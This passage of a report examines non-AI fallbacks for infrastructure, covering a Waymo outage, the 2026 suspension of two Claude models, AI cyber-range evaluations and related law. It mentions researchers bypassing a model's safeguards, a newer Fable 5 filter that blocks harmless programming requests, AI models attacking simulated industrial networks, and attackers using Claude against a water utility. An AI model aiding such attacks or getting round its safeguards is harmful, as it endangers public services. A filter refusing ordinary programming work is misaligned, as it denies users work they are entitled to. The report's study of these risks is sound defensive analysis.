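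Passengers therefore had no Waymo service in the city for the rest of that evening. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of the company's cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 retrievals. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

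The 96% figure offers limited reassurance because it doesn't distinguish two-minute stops from 40-minute ones, and a few long stops in bad locations can do more harm than many short ones.

Much of the disruption affected people who were not Waymo's customers. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed jointly with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way. Another car blocked a fire engine or similar unit on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Stationary Waymo cars also blocked seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

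Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The city received more reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m. than at any other time, so suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets.

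SFMTA acknowledges that the overall effect is hard to measure because staff had more urgent work than recording incidents, and the power cut itself caused much disruption. It identified 42 incidents that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA also reports that during an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

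Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it gives the AI more authority in unusual conditions. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the remote workers used to catch a mistake.

At a hearing in March, city politicians doubted that the changes would be enough (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The regulator's staff later asked Waymo for more information, including its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to a letter from the regulator (CPUC, 2026). Waymo supplied this in May 2026.

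### The withdrawal of two Claude models, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity, which includes finding weaknesses in software before attackers do. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards.

Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company disabled both models for everyone.

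According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued that the method exposed no unusual capability. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. An operator relying on the model would have struggled to predict its loss from the supplier's technical record, because the model had not broken down.

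Anthropic's other models remained available, so users could switch to an older one or to another company's model. Requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked were already being passed to Claude Opus 4.8, so at least one substitute was in regular use. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same software weaknesses that Fable 5 identified in the Amazon report, though this is evidence about only one set of weaknesses. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, so Mythos 5 users probably lost some capability even if they switched at once.

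A substitute from another American company might not have been fully independent either, because one government can make both suppliers restrict their models for the same reason. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model during the same period under government pressure.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, until 1 July. The US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a first group on 26 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that this group was around 100 US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. They had been without the model for about two weeks, and other users waited longer.

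No infrastructure operator appears to have publicly reported that the withdrawal affected its service. Anthropic's statements and the article by Wingrove and Metz mention no such report. The lack of reports is weak evidence that nothing happened, because operators have little reason to announce such a problem and security staff often cannot discuss their work.

Still, a large effect on service would be surprising. The models had been available for only three days, too little time for most operators to come to depend on them for an essential process. The known use of Mythos 5 in infrastructure was for security work, not for controlling pumps or breakers. If the pause did harm, it was probably by delaying the discovery of a weakness. An attack through that weakness might come months later without anyone connecting it to the pause.

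The extent of the harm to users is unknown. One lasting problem is that Fable 5 came back with a new filter, which blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming and passes them to Opus 4.8. A utility that had tested the model before 12 June would therefore need to repeat its tests, even though the model's name had not changed.

### The US flight ground stop of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights in the US for more than four hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed overloaded switches and routers that had begun delivering inconsistent data, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). Controllers shut down the affected systems as a precaution. The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026)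 reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ruled out a cyberattack and any link to a Microsoft outage at the time.

None of these official statements suggests that AI was the cause. The FAA had recently begun to introduce an AI-enhanced tool called SMART, but its maker denied any connection (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*). The denial proves little by itself, but it is consistent with Duffy's explanation.

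The official account explains why controllers stopped departures but not why a backup could not allow them to continue. Aircraft already in the air continued to their destinations, so the ground stop reached a safe state by interrupting service. Tracking services counted roughly 10,000 cancelled flights by late that evening.

An earlier failure of conventional telecommunications, not AI, stopped flights at two Dallas airports for about five hours in September 2025. The FAA said a contractor had failed to make sure that the redundant equipment worked, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop*. American Airlines' chief operating officer, citing the FAA, said that two cut fibre-optic cables had affected both the primary and the secondary data path.

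### Comparing the cases

The table covers the four main cases. The first two concern conventional automation and the last two concern AI.

| Case | Loss | Fallback | Duration | Service that continued | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control of substations | Manual operation | Several hours without power; constrained operation still in place after 64 days | None for about 225,000 customers until reconnection; small effect nationally | Extra manual work; total unknown |
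| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Computer and production systems | Manual procedures | Most operations at normal capacity after a week; rebuilding took longer | Close to normal in four business areas; 70–80% in most of Extruded Solutions after a week | 300–350 million crowns in the first full week |
| Waymo, 2025 | Quick answers from remote workers | Cars waited; Waymo then parked or recalled them | About an hour of long delays, then no service until the next day | Most stopped cars eventually drove on; no rides after 5:55 p.m. | Delays to an ambulance, fire crews and public transport; at least 63 retrievals |
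| Claude models, 2026 | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older or rival models, for users who switched | 19 days for Fable 5; about two weeks for the first Mythos 5 users | No known effect on infrastructure services | Unknown |

Staff who can handle one failure can be overwhelmed by many at once. Waymo's remote workers usually answered promptly, and a backlog formed only when much of the fleet needed help within the same hour. A utility with one technician for ten pumping stations should therefore test what happens when all ten AI controllers stop together.

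How long a fallback may have to last also deserves more attention than it usually gets. Ukrainian staff restored the power in hours, but their companies worked under constraints for more than two months. A PLC that can run the pumping station overnight may not be enough if the supplier needs months to explain what went wrong with the AI. The operator needs spare parts and a staff rota for a fallback of that length.

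The Ukrainian and San Francisco cases support the earlier argument for independence. The Ukrainian attackers damaged many of the recovery tools, but they could not stop workers from operating breakers by hand. In San Francisco, a single power cut put out traffic lights, affected Waymo's own facilities and knocked out mobile networks, just when the cars needed more help than usual.

An operator's own figures can leave out much of the harm. The city could learn little about the ambulance from Waymo's count of stops, so it had to assemble that part of the record from its own calls and dispatch logs. The pumping station's utility should likewise ask the fire brigade and the hospital how long they could manage with low water pressure, because its own records would show only a tank level.

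None of these cases shows an AI controller handing an industrial process to an older, fixed-logic controller. Waymo's AI controls physical equipment, but its fallback was to stop and wait for people. The Claude models were not known to control any equipment. Operators therefore need engineering analysis and on-site tests to be confident that a PLC can take over at a pumping station. These cases can help them decide what the tests should cover.

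The four cases are also a selected sample, well documented because they were large, involved an attack or drew regulators' attention. Waymo first claimed confidentiality for its data on stops, then voluntarily disclosed the figures after the regulator had asked for them. Operators usually have no reason to publish anything when a fallback works without trouble, and they have good reason not to disclose small failures. It is therefore impossible to calculate how often fallbacks succeed from these cases.

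Publicity is also a poor measure of how often failures happen. After the ground stop and other widely reported failures in November 2026, a CISA official compared that period's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found only a slight increase, according to MeriTalk (2026). For AI, Perez examined 1,213 incidents of harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. That 80% provides no information about fallbacks, because nothing had to take over.

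## Is old equipment secure enough to keep, and is it worth the cost?

Ukrainian workers restored electricity after a cyberattack in 2015 by closing breakers by hand, which the attackers could not prevent over a network. Manual equipment is often old, but an old device with a network connection can be easier to attack than a new one. A fallback is safer if it is simple, because engineers can check everything it does, and if it is isolated, because an attacker then needs physical access.

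| Equipment | Old | Simple | Isolated | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float switch in a tank | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ice, limescale or a worn contact |
| Old PLC on the plant network | Yes | Fairly | No | It may obey anyone who reaches the network |
| Old control-room server without vendor support | Yes | No | No | Known software flaws that nobody will fix |
| New relay circuit wired directly to a pump | No | Yes | Yes | Tampering by someone at the station |
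| New PLC with remote access for its vendor | No | Fairly | No | A stolen vendor password |

An operator can buy a new, isolated system as a fallback. *The Challenges Of Federal Government Procurement* (Brooks, 2013) describes a controls upgrade at a nuclear facility in which the designers chose not to use networking protocols.

A long service record is good evidence that equipment is reliable, but weaker evidence that it is secure against attack. Decades of normal operation give accidental faults many chances to appear, but rarely produce the unusual inputs that attackers look for. POWER magazine reported in April 2026 that an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

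### Why old equipment is often easy to attack

Many industrial protocols date from a time when only a plant's own staff could connect to its equipment. The original version of Modbus, a common protocol from 1979, can't check who sent a command. If the old PLC at the hypothetical pumping station uses it, an attacker on the same network doesn't need to find a software flaw, because the PLC will accept an ordinary stop command from them.

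A patch may not fix a security weakness in an industrial control system. A task force convened by the US Department of Energy identified 20 categories of vulnerability in these systems. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*, they include problems caused by design, architecture, operation and human factors, as well as errors in building the system.

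Where a patch exists, installing it can take months or years. Patching substations and power plants often requires a planned outage, help from the vendor and a regulator's approval, according to POWER magazine. Testimony in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) adds that grid equipment is spread over large areas and actively scanning its networks can be difficult.

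Analogue equipment avoids most of these problems because it has no software to reprogram. But its parts wear out, its settings drift, and a broken relay may go unnoticed for years because it cannot report its own fault. Replacements can also be scarce. According to Utility Dive, the nuclear industry has argued that ageing digital equipment is easier to replace than analogue equipment, which may be decades old and no longer available. The industry wanted approval for digital upgrades, so it had a reason to stress the problem. Upkeep also gets harder as technicians retire, because they may be the only people who know why someone changed a setting 20 years ago.

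### What AI changed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within weeks. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating.

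Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and 75 of them, or 14%, had a patch. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were likely to follow, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

If the manufacturer has stopped supporting an old PLC, every flaw found in it stays unpatched for as long as the PLC is in use. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER magazine, expects a glut of unsupported software because many companies will secure their current products and abandon older versions. He works for a supplier to the industry, but the prediction is plausible because developers' time is limited.

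Security specialists have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. His argument offers little reassurance to owners of old PLCs, because if other models are just as good, more attackers can already use one. The security company VulnCheck questions whether the flaws are as severe as Claude rated them and whether an attacker could reach the affected component. Reachability matters for a fallback because a flaw in an isolated device is much harder to exploit.

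None of these figures measures how many flaws AI can find in old industrial controllers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says about 150 more organisations would join the project, including some from the power and water industries, but gives no results for them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models as attackers on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). An early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* cautions that this failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck in the office-computer sections. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability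 advancing?* reported that a newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them.

In December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a better-protected cyber range called Zero Energy in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run with the newer model took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The range simulates a company's research network, not a plant. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security staff were there to respond. The range also had none of the old systems that many real networks contain, which can make those networks easier to attack.

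Restricting access to the strongest AI models gives operators only a little time before attackers can get similar ones. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber tests. That lag is short compared with the service life of a programmable logic controller (PLC), which may be 15 years.

AI assistance doesn't guarantee that an attack succeeds. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* mentions attackers who used Claude against a Mexican water utility and identified monitoring interfaces, but failed to breach the operational controls. The article reports on a study by the security company Frenos, which found that three leading models produced workable attack plans for simulated infrastructure in about 90% of attempts, although models sometimes left out critical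 steps or assumed access they did not have. Frenos recommends stronger separation between networks, which also protects equipment that nobody can patch.

### Protecting equipment that nobody can patch

After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to take offline any legacy system they cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. A water utility could do this by disconnecting its old PLC from the network instead of scrapping it.

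Where some connection has to remain, engineers can limit it through segmentation, which divides the network into zones and lets only necessary traffic pass between them. At the pumping station, the PLC and the pumps would be in one zone and the AI controller in another, so an attacker who had compromised the AI's updates would still have to get past a firewall to reach the PLC. Segmentation works only if it is configured correctly. In the Zero Energy test, a misconfigured router let an AI model fake connections from inside the network and reach protected services.

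A one-way data link, or unidirectional gateway, is stricter. It lets the PLC send out readings and alarms, so staff can see whether the PLC works, but nobody can start the PLC from the office. The runtime monitor also needs a way to hand control to the PLC, and a single hard-wired contact is enough. Because the contact can only be open or closed, an attacker could use it to trigger a needless switchover but not to load a new program.

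An allow-list names the programs that may run, or the messages that may pass, and blocks everything else. It suits a PLC better than an office computer because a PLC exchanges the same few kinds of message every day. The firewall could let the control-room screen read the tank level but block any message that changes a pump setting. A list that checks only network addresses is weaker, since an attacker may be able to fake an address.

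The utility should also keep an offline spare, a second PLC of the same model with the working program already loaded and no connection to anything. Malware that wrecks the connected PLC cannot reach the spare. But the spare has the same flaws, so staff must close the attacker's route before they install it. Its battery and other parts age on the shelf, so staff should switch it on every few months to check it.

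Staff can't rely on a backup copy of the PLC's program until someone has restored it. The copy may be out of date, or loading it may require software that runs only on a laptop the utility has thrown away. Staff can test the copy by loading it onto the spare PLC, connecting the spare to a simulated tank, and checking that it starts and stops the pumps at the right levels. If a new PLC takes 12 weeks to arrive and staff can install the tested spare in four hours, having the spare keeps the station from going almost three months without its fallback.

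Isolation is rarely complete, because technicians still connect laptops and memory sticks to disconnected equipment. The TRITON attackers reached safety controllers through a computer that engineers used to program them. The utility should therefore reserve one laptop for the PLC and never connect it to the internet. It also has to practise working in isolation, which operators should plan for under the official CI Fortify guidance.

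### The US programme on analogue and manual backups

The attack on Ukraine led US senators to reconsider older technology. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources noted that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. A group of senators introduced the first version of the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016. Defense Daily's *Senate Panel Advances Bill Pushing Energy Sector To Adopt Analog Technology* describes a later version as a two-year pilot programme to study moving energy systems to analogue controls. PubKGroup reports that the bill's authors called this a "retro" approach.

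The Act became law in December 2019 as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, the pilot had to identify new classes of vulnerability and evaluate technology and standards for isolating and defending the most critical systems. The committee's version authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. Participation was voluntary, and the bill created no power to make new rules.

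The task force brought together people from 35 organisations. The Department of Energy's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022) lists its main results: the 20 categories of vulnerability, a model network design for electricity companies, a searchable table of more than 75 security standards, and a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. Such engineering uses design decisions and physical controls, such as the float switch at the pumping station, to prevent attacks or limit their consequences. The strategy also covers existing and legacy infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *DOE Will Release National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy Next Week*.

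The Department's list contains no analogue or manual device. The results may help engineers design safer plants, but they are not evidence of how well a "retro" backup works or what it costs. An earlier version of the bill, printed in U.S. *Senate Report 115-246*, required an analysis of whether each method studied was feasible. A utility deciding whether to keep its relays would learn more from that analysis than from a table of standards.

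Congress wrote the Act in response to cyberattacks on control systems, not to failures of AI. The Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan* puts the security of AI in energy systems under a separate programme.

### Navigation beacons kept for the loss of GPS

Aircraft can work out their direction from radio beacons on the ground called VORs (very high frequency omnidirectional ranges). GPS has replaced them as the main method of navigation, but its signals are weak and vulnerable to jamming and to false signals. The FAA therefore decided to keep a smaller set of VORs, the Minimum Operational Network, as a fallback across the contiguous United States.

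According to the FAA's *Very High Frequency Omnidirectional Range Minimum Operational Network (VOR MON)*, an aircraft that loses GPS should at least be able to receive a beacon from 5,000 feet above the ground, and either fly on from beacon to beacon or reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. The FAA's *Backup Navigation During a GPS Disruption* (2025) explains how fewer beacons can provide this service. The FAA extended the approved range of a beacon at that height from 40 to 70 nautical miles. This roughly triples the area each beacon covers and requires no new equipment on aircraft. In July 2025 the FAA planned to keep 594 beacons and remove 302.

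The FAA also asks pilots to keep up their skills by practising landing approaches with the beacons. It tells them not to load these approaches into the GPS, because they would then be practising with the system that is supposed to have failed.

Maintaining the old beacons has been the harder part. Lawrence (2026) announced in *FAA Navigation Programs Update* that the programme would close in July 2026, after the removal of 215 beacons, because of limited funds and other priorities. More beacons will therefore remain than the FAA had planned, but the programme never paid for their maintenance. Most are over 30 years old and "becoming unsustainable", and the FAA has no contract to buy replacements. One of its options is to take parts from other beacons. An older report in *Flying* put the cost of replacing the network of almost 1,000 beacons at $1 billion, or about $1 million each.

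Beacon coverage is also incomplete. The FAA's *Distribution of known areas of low-altitude VOR gaps in coverage* (2026), a proposal from the beacon programme, states that many beacons are out of service and that gaps remain partly because the programme is ending early. It recommends shading the gaps on pilots' charts. Other operators could likewise tell their staff which parts of a fallback are currently out of order.

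The beacons are a backup for GPS, not for AI, but the same method applies to AI. The pumping station's utility could, for example, require the tank to stay above 700 m³ for a month without the AI, and then keep only the equipment, spares and staff needed to do that. The FAA's experience also suggests that a utility should set aside money for upkeep when it decides to keep a fallback.

### How much a fallback is worth

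A simple calculation can set an upper limit on that money. Suppose a large utility has a 10% chance each year of a disruption that lasts three days. It would lose $2 million a day without a fallback and $0.5 million a day with one. The fallback then saves, on average,

0.10 × 3 × ($2,000,000 − $500,000) = $450,000 a year

The utility can justify spending up to this amount each year on parts, security, exercises and staff. The probability is the least certain number, and the limit changes in proportion to it, from $225,000 at a 5% chance to $900,000 at a 20% chance.

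The calculation assumes that the fallback always works. If it fails in 30% of disruptions, as the pumping station's PLC did in the earlier example with a shared sensor, the fallback's value falls to $315,000. A separate sensor that cut the failure rate to 4% would raise the value to $432,000, so the sensor would be worth up to $117,000 a year to this utility.

Weak security also reduces the fallback's value. Suppose the fallback normally works, but its network connection adds a 2% yearly chance of an attack that disables both the fallback and the main system for three days. Such attacks would cost an average of 0.02 × 3 × $2 million = $120,000 a year, reducing the fallback's value to $330,000. Disconnecting it would save the utility money if doing so cost less than $120,000 a year.

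The fallback's age doesn't affect the calculation. If scarce parts make the old PLC cost $80,000 a year to maintain, and a new one that is just as simple and isolated costs $50,000 a year including its purchase, the utility should buy the new one.

### Long disruptions, rare disasters and losses to the public

Disruptions that average three days can vary widely in length. Suppose nine out of ten last one day and the tenth lasts 21 days. The average is still three days, but if the utility has enough staff and fuel to run the fallback for only a week, the fallback covers an average of 1.6 days per disruption and is worth $240,000 a year instead of $450,000. Daily losses may also grow as a disruption continues. For example, a hospital with its own water tank can manage for a day but probably not for three weeks.

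An average yearly saving doesn't show how large a single loss could be. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and the fallback would prevent $450 million of losses in it, the average saving is also $450,000 a year. Over 30 years, the utility has a 96% chance of at least one ordinary disruption like those in the first example, but only a 3% chance of the disaster. A manager could therefore pay for the fallback for a whole career, never need it and reasonably feel that it was a waste. The utility could probably absorb an extra $4.5 million loss from an ordinary disruption, but an extra $450 million might bankrupt it. An operator that could not survive the worst case has good reason to spend more on a fallback than the average justifies.

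The utility's accounts also leave out most of other people's losses. Morimanno, in *Resilience and AI risk*, cites an estimate that the cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy more than £2 billion, including disruption to suppliers. Morimanno works for a security company, and the figure does not separate the carmaker's losses from everyone else's. Even so, people can usually wait much longer for a new car than for water.

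Suppose a disruption at the large utility costs its customers another $5 million a day, and the fallback reduces this to $1 million. That adds 0.10 × 3 × $4 million = $1.2 million to the fallback's yearly value, for a total of $1.65 million. A utility that counts only its own losses would pay at most $450,000 a year. If an adequate fallback costs $1 million a year, it is worth having, but the utility will probably not buy it unless the public shares the cost or the law requires it.

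## What do laws and official guidance require?

A utility that considers only its own losses may decide against a fallback that the public needs, so legal requirements matter. Binding rules in the European Union and the United States require operators to plan for disruptions, and the EU also requires suppliers of some AI systems to include a way to stop them. None of the main rules expressly requires operators to keep a non-AI fallback. The clearest request for one is in voluntary guidance.

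### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

On 3 December 2025, CISA and other agencies from seven countries published principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies recommend that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also update their existing safety and incident-response procedures to cover how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

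The guidance contains no numerical thresholds for this, so each operator has to choose its own. At the pumping station, the monitor's switching point is a safety threshold, and the limit on low days in a week is a performance threshold. Crossing either one should return control to the PLC.

CISA also recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI component changes control logic, the operator should add points at which a person has to intervene. Because CISA recommends only limiting automatic control, its guidance does not rule out systems like the Swiss grid's Optimizer.

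The warning against letting language models make safety decisions applies to decisions about preventing physical harm to people or property. A language model could still summarise maintenance notes, but it should not decide whether to restart a pump after the float switch has cut the power. The warning is harder to apply when a model only recommends an action and a hurried operator accepts it.

The guidance advises operators to negotiate contracts that let them switch off AI features, and to ask whether a product can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor. A utility has the most bargaining power before it signs.

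This guidance is all voluntary, and CISA sets no deadline. CISA also notes that current international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office IT. A certificate under one of them is therefore weak evidence that a component is fit to control a pump.

### Planning for months of isolation

In May 2026, CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare operators for attacks during an international conflict. Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators should assume that telecommunications, vendors and other outside services will be unreliable, and that attackers will have some access to the OT network. They should identify critical customers, such as nearby military bases, decide how much service these customers need, and prepare to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". They should also practise replacing equipment or switching to manual operation in case isolation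 fails. Power Magazine emphasises that the goal is to keep delivering essential services while disconnected, rather than to shut down defensively.

CISA modelled the initiative on Australian advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a more precise target for operators, who should be able to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems quickly.

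CI Fortify is a response to cyberattacks, but it also directly affects AI. An operator who isolates the plant immediately loses any controller that runs in the cloud. A controller on site may keep running, but without its weather forecasts and electricity prices, and its supplier cannot update it over the network for three months. If the PLC could not take over, staff would have to run the pumps by hand around the clock for that whole period.

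In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a more detailed guide with CISA and other partners. It recommends isolating systems in stages as the threat grows. In its example, an electricity transmission company first cuts off remote workers, second cuts off remote access from its own premises, and third closes all connections between OT and other networks. It then closes the less important connections to other operators' OT, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. A cloud-based pump controller would lose its connection at the third stage, so the PLC should take over before then.

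The guide also recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss a dependency. It acknowledges that isolated systems fall behind on security patches and that staff rely more on memory sticks, which can carry malware. Full physical isolation may also be impossible for an operator whose scattered sites communicate through a telephone company's network. That operator should use strong encryption and prepare for the loss of the connection.

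CI Fortify is voluntary too, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects it to become a federal baseline that operators will find hard to ignore after an incident (*CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*). This prediction is reasonable, since a regulator investigating a long outage would probably ask why the operator had not followed official advice.

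### When the EU AI Act covers infrastructure

The EU AI Act is binding, and most of its strict duties apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory recitals describe safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but that the infrastructure can function without, such as water-pressure monitors. Software used only for cybersecurity does not qualify as a safety component.

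It is unclear whether the AI controller at the pumping station would be high-risk. It runs the pumps and saves electricity, so it doesn't fit the recital's description well. But the Act's general definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers health or safety, and a controller failure that left the tank empty could do that. A model that replaced the float switch would almost certainly be high-risk, though one that only forecasts demand probably isn't. The controller could therefore face lighter duties than a small model that monitors the pressure, even though the town depends on the controller every day.

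The EU AI Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the supplier to enable the people overseeing the system to halt it in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, with measures against threats such as poisoned training data and adversarial inputs where appropriate. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it and, in certain circumstances, report a risk and suspend use.

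These articles don't require a non-AI fallback. As Perez points out, Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as something that robustness "may" include. A utility can therefore be legally required to stop using its AI controller without being required to have a replacement ready.

If a system breaks the rules, national authorities must also require the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within fifteen working days at most. Suppose the utility has scrapped its PLC and a new one takes 12 weeks to arrive. If the supplier withdraws the AI controller after three weeks, the station will have neither controller for the next nine weeks.

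The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Shelby described the change as provisional, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already in service before the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use. Some AI controllers in infrastructure may therefore remain exempt from these duties for years.

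### EU duties to keep the service running

Two EU directives deal with the service itself, whether or not it uses AI. Each member state has to put them into national law.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. These organisations must manage the risks to their networks, including those from suppliers, and plan for business continuity, backups and disaster recovery. Member states had to apply these rules from October 2024, but many were late.

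The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers dangers such as natural disasters, accidents and sabotage. Member states had until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators it applies to. Once notified, an operator has nine months to assess its risks and ten months to take measures, including continuity planning and finding alternative supply chains.

Neither directive requires a non-AI fallback, and a small town's water utility may fall outside both. But an operator that can't run its service without one AI supplier would struggle to show that its continuity planning is adequate. A regulator asking about a fallback may therefore find the directives' general duties more useful than the AI Act, because they concern the service itself and apply even if the AI isn't high-risk.

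### US electricity standards, NIST and state regulators

In the United States, an operator's duties depend heavily on its sector. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Two of them, CIP-008 and CIP-009, require plans for responding to and recovering from cyber incidents. Perez notes that neither requires operators to be able to deliver electricity without AI.

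Another NERC standard, EOP-008, comes closer by requiring organisations that run the transmission grid to be able to continue their work if they lose their main control centre. The main and backup capabilities must not depend on each other, and switching to the backup may take at most two hours. Organisations must test this arrangement every year, running the backup for at least two continuous hours. The standard shows that regulators can write enforceable rules on independence, switchover time and testing. However, these requirements do not stop both control centres from running the same AI model, which could make the same mistake in both.

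Drinking-water systems have no equivalent of NERC. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, those serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to automated systems, and update their emergency plans every five years. The Act doesn't require them to keep equipment that works without AI.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. This covers stopping the AI but not replacing it. NIST has begun adapting the framework to critical infrastructure, and that version will also be voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory.

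State utility regulators could have a large influence because they approve the prices that many private utilities charge. They can decide, for example, whether customers pay for maintaining an old controller. But only Arizona's regulator had formally examined AI in the energy industry by August 2026, according to Mondaq.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems and cut off users, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It would cover systems that were trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power, are offered to others, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

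After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to suspend or shut down the system. Qualifying incidents include unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Violating the emergency provisions could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

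The bill's backup provision is weak. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring a way to move operations that depend on the AI "to a backup system or an earlier version", but could decide not to require one. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. Any requirement would apply to the AI company, not the utility that uses its model. Operations moved to an earlier version of the same model would also still depend on AI.

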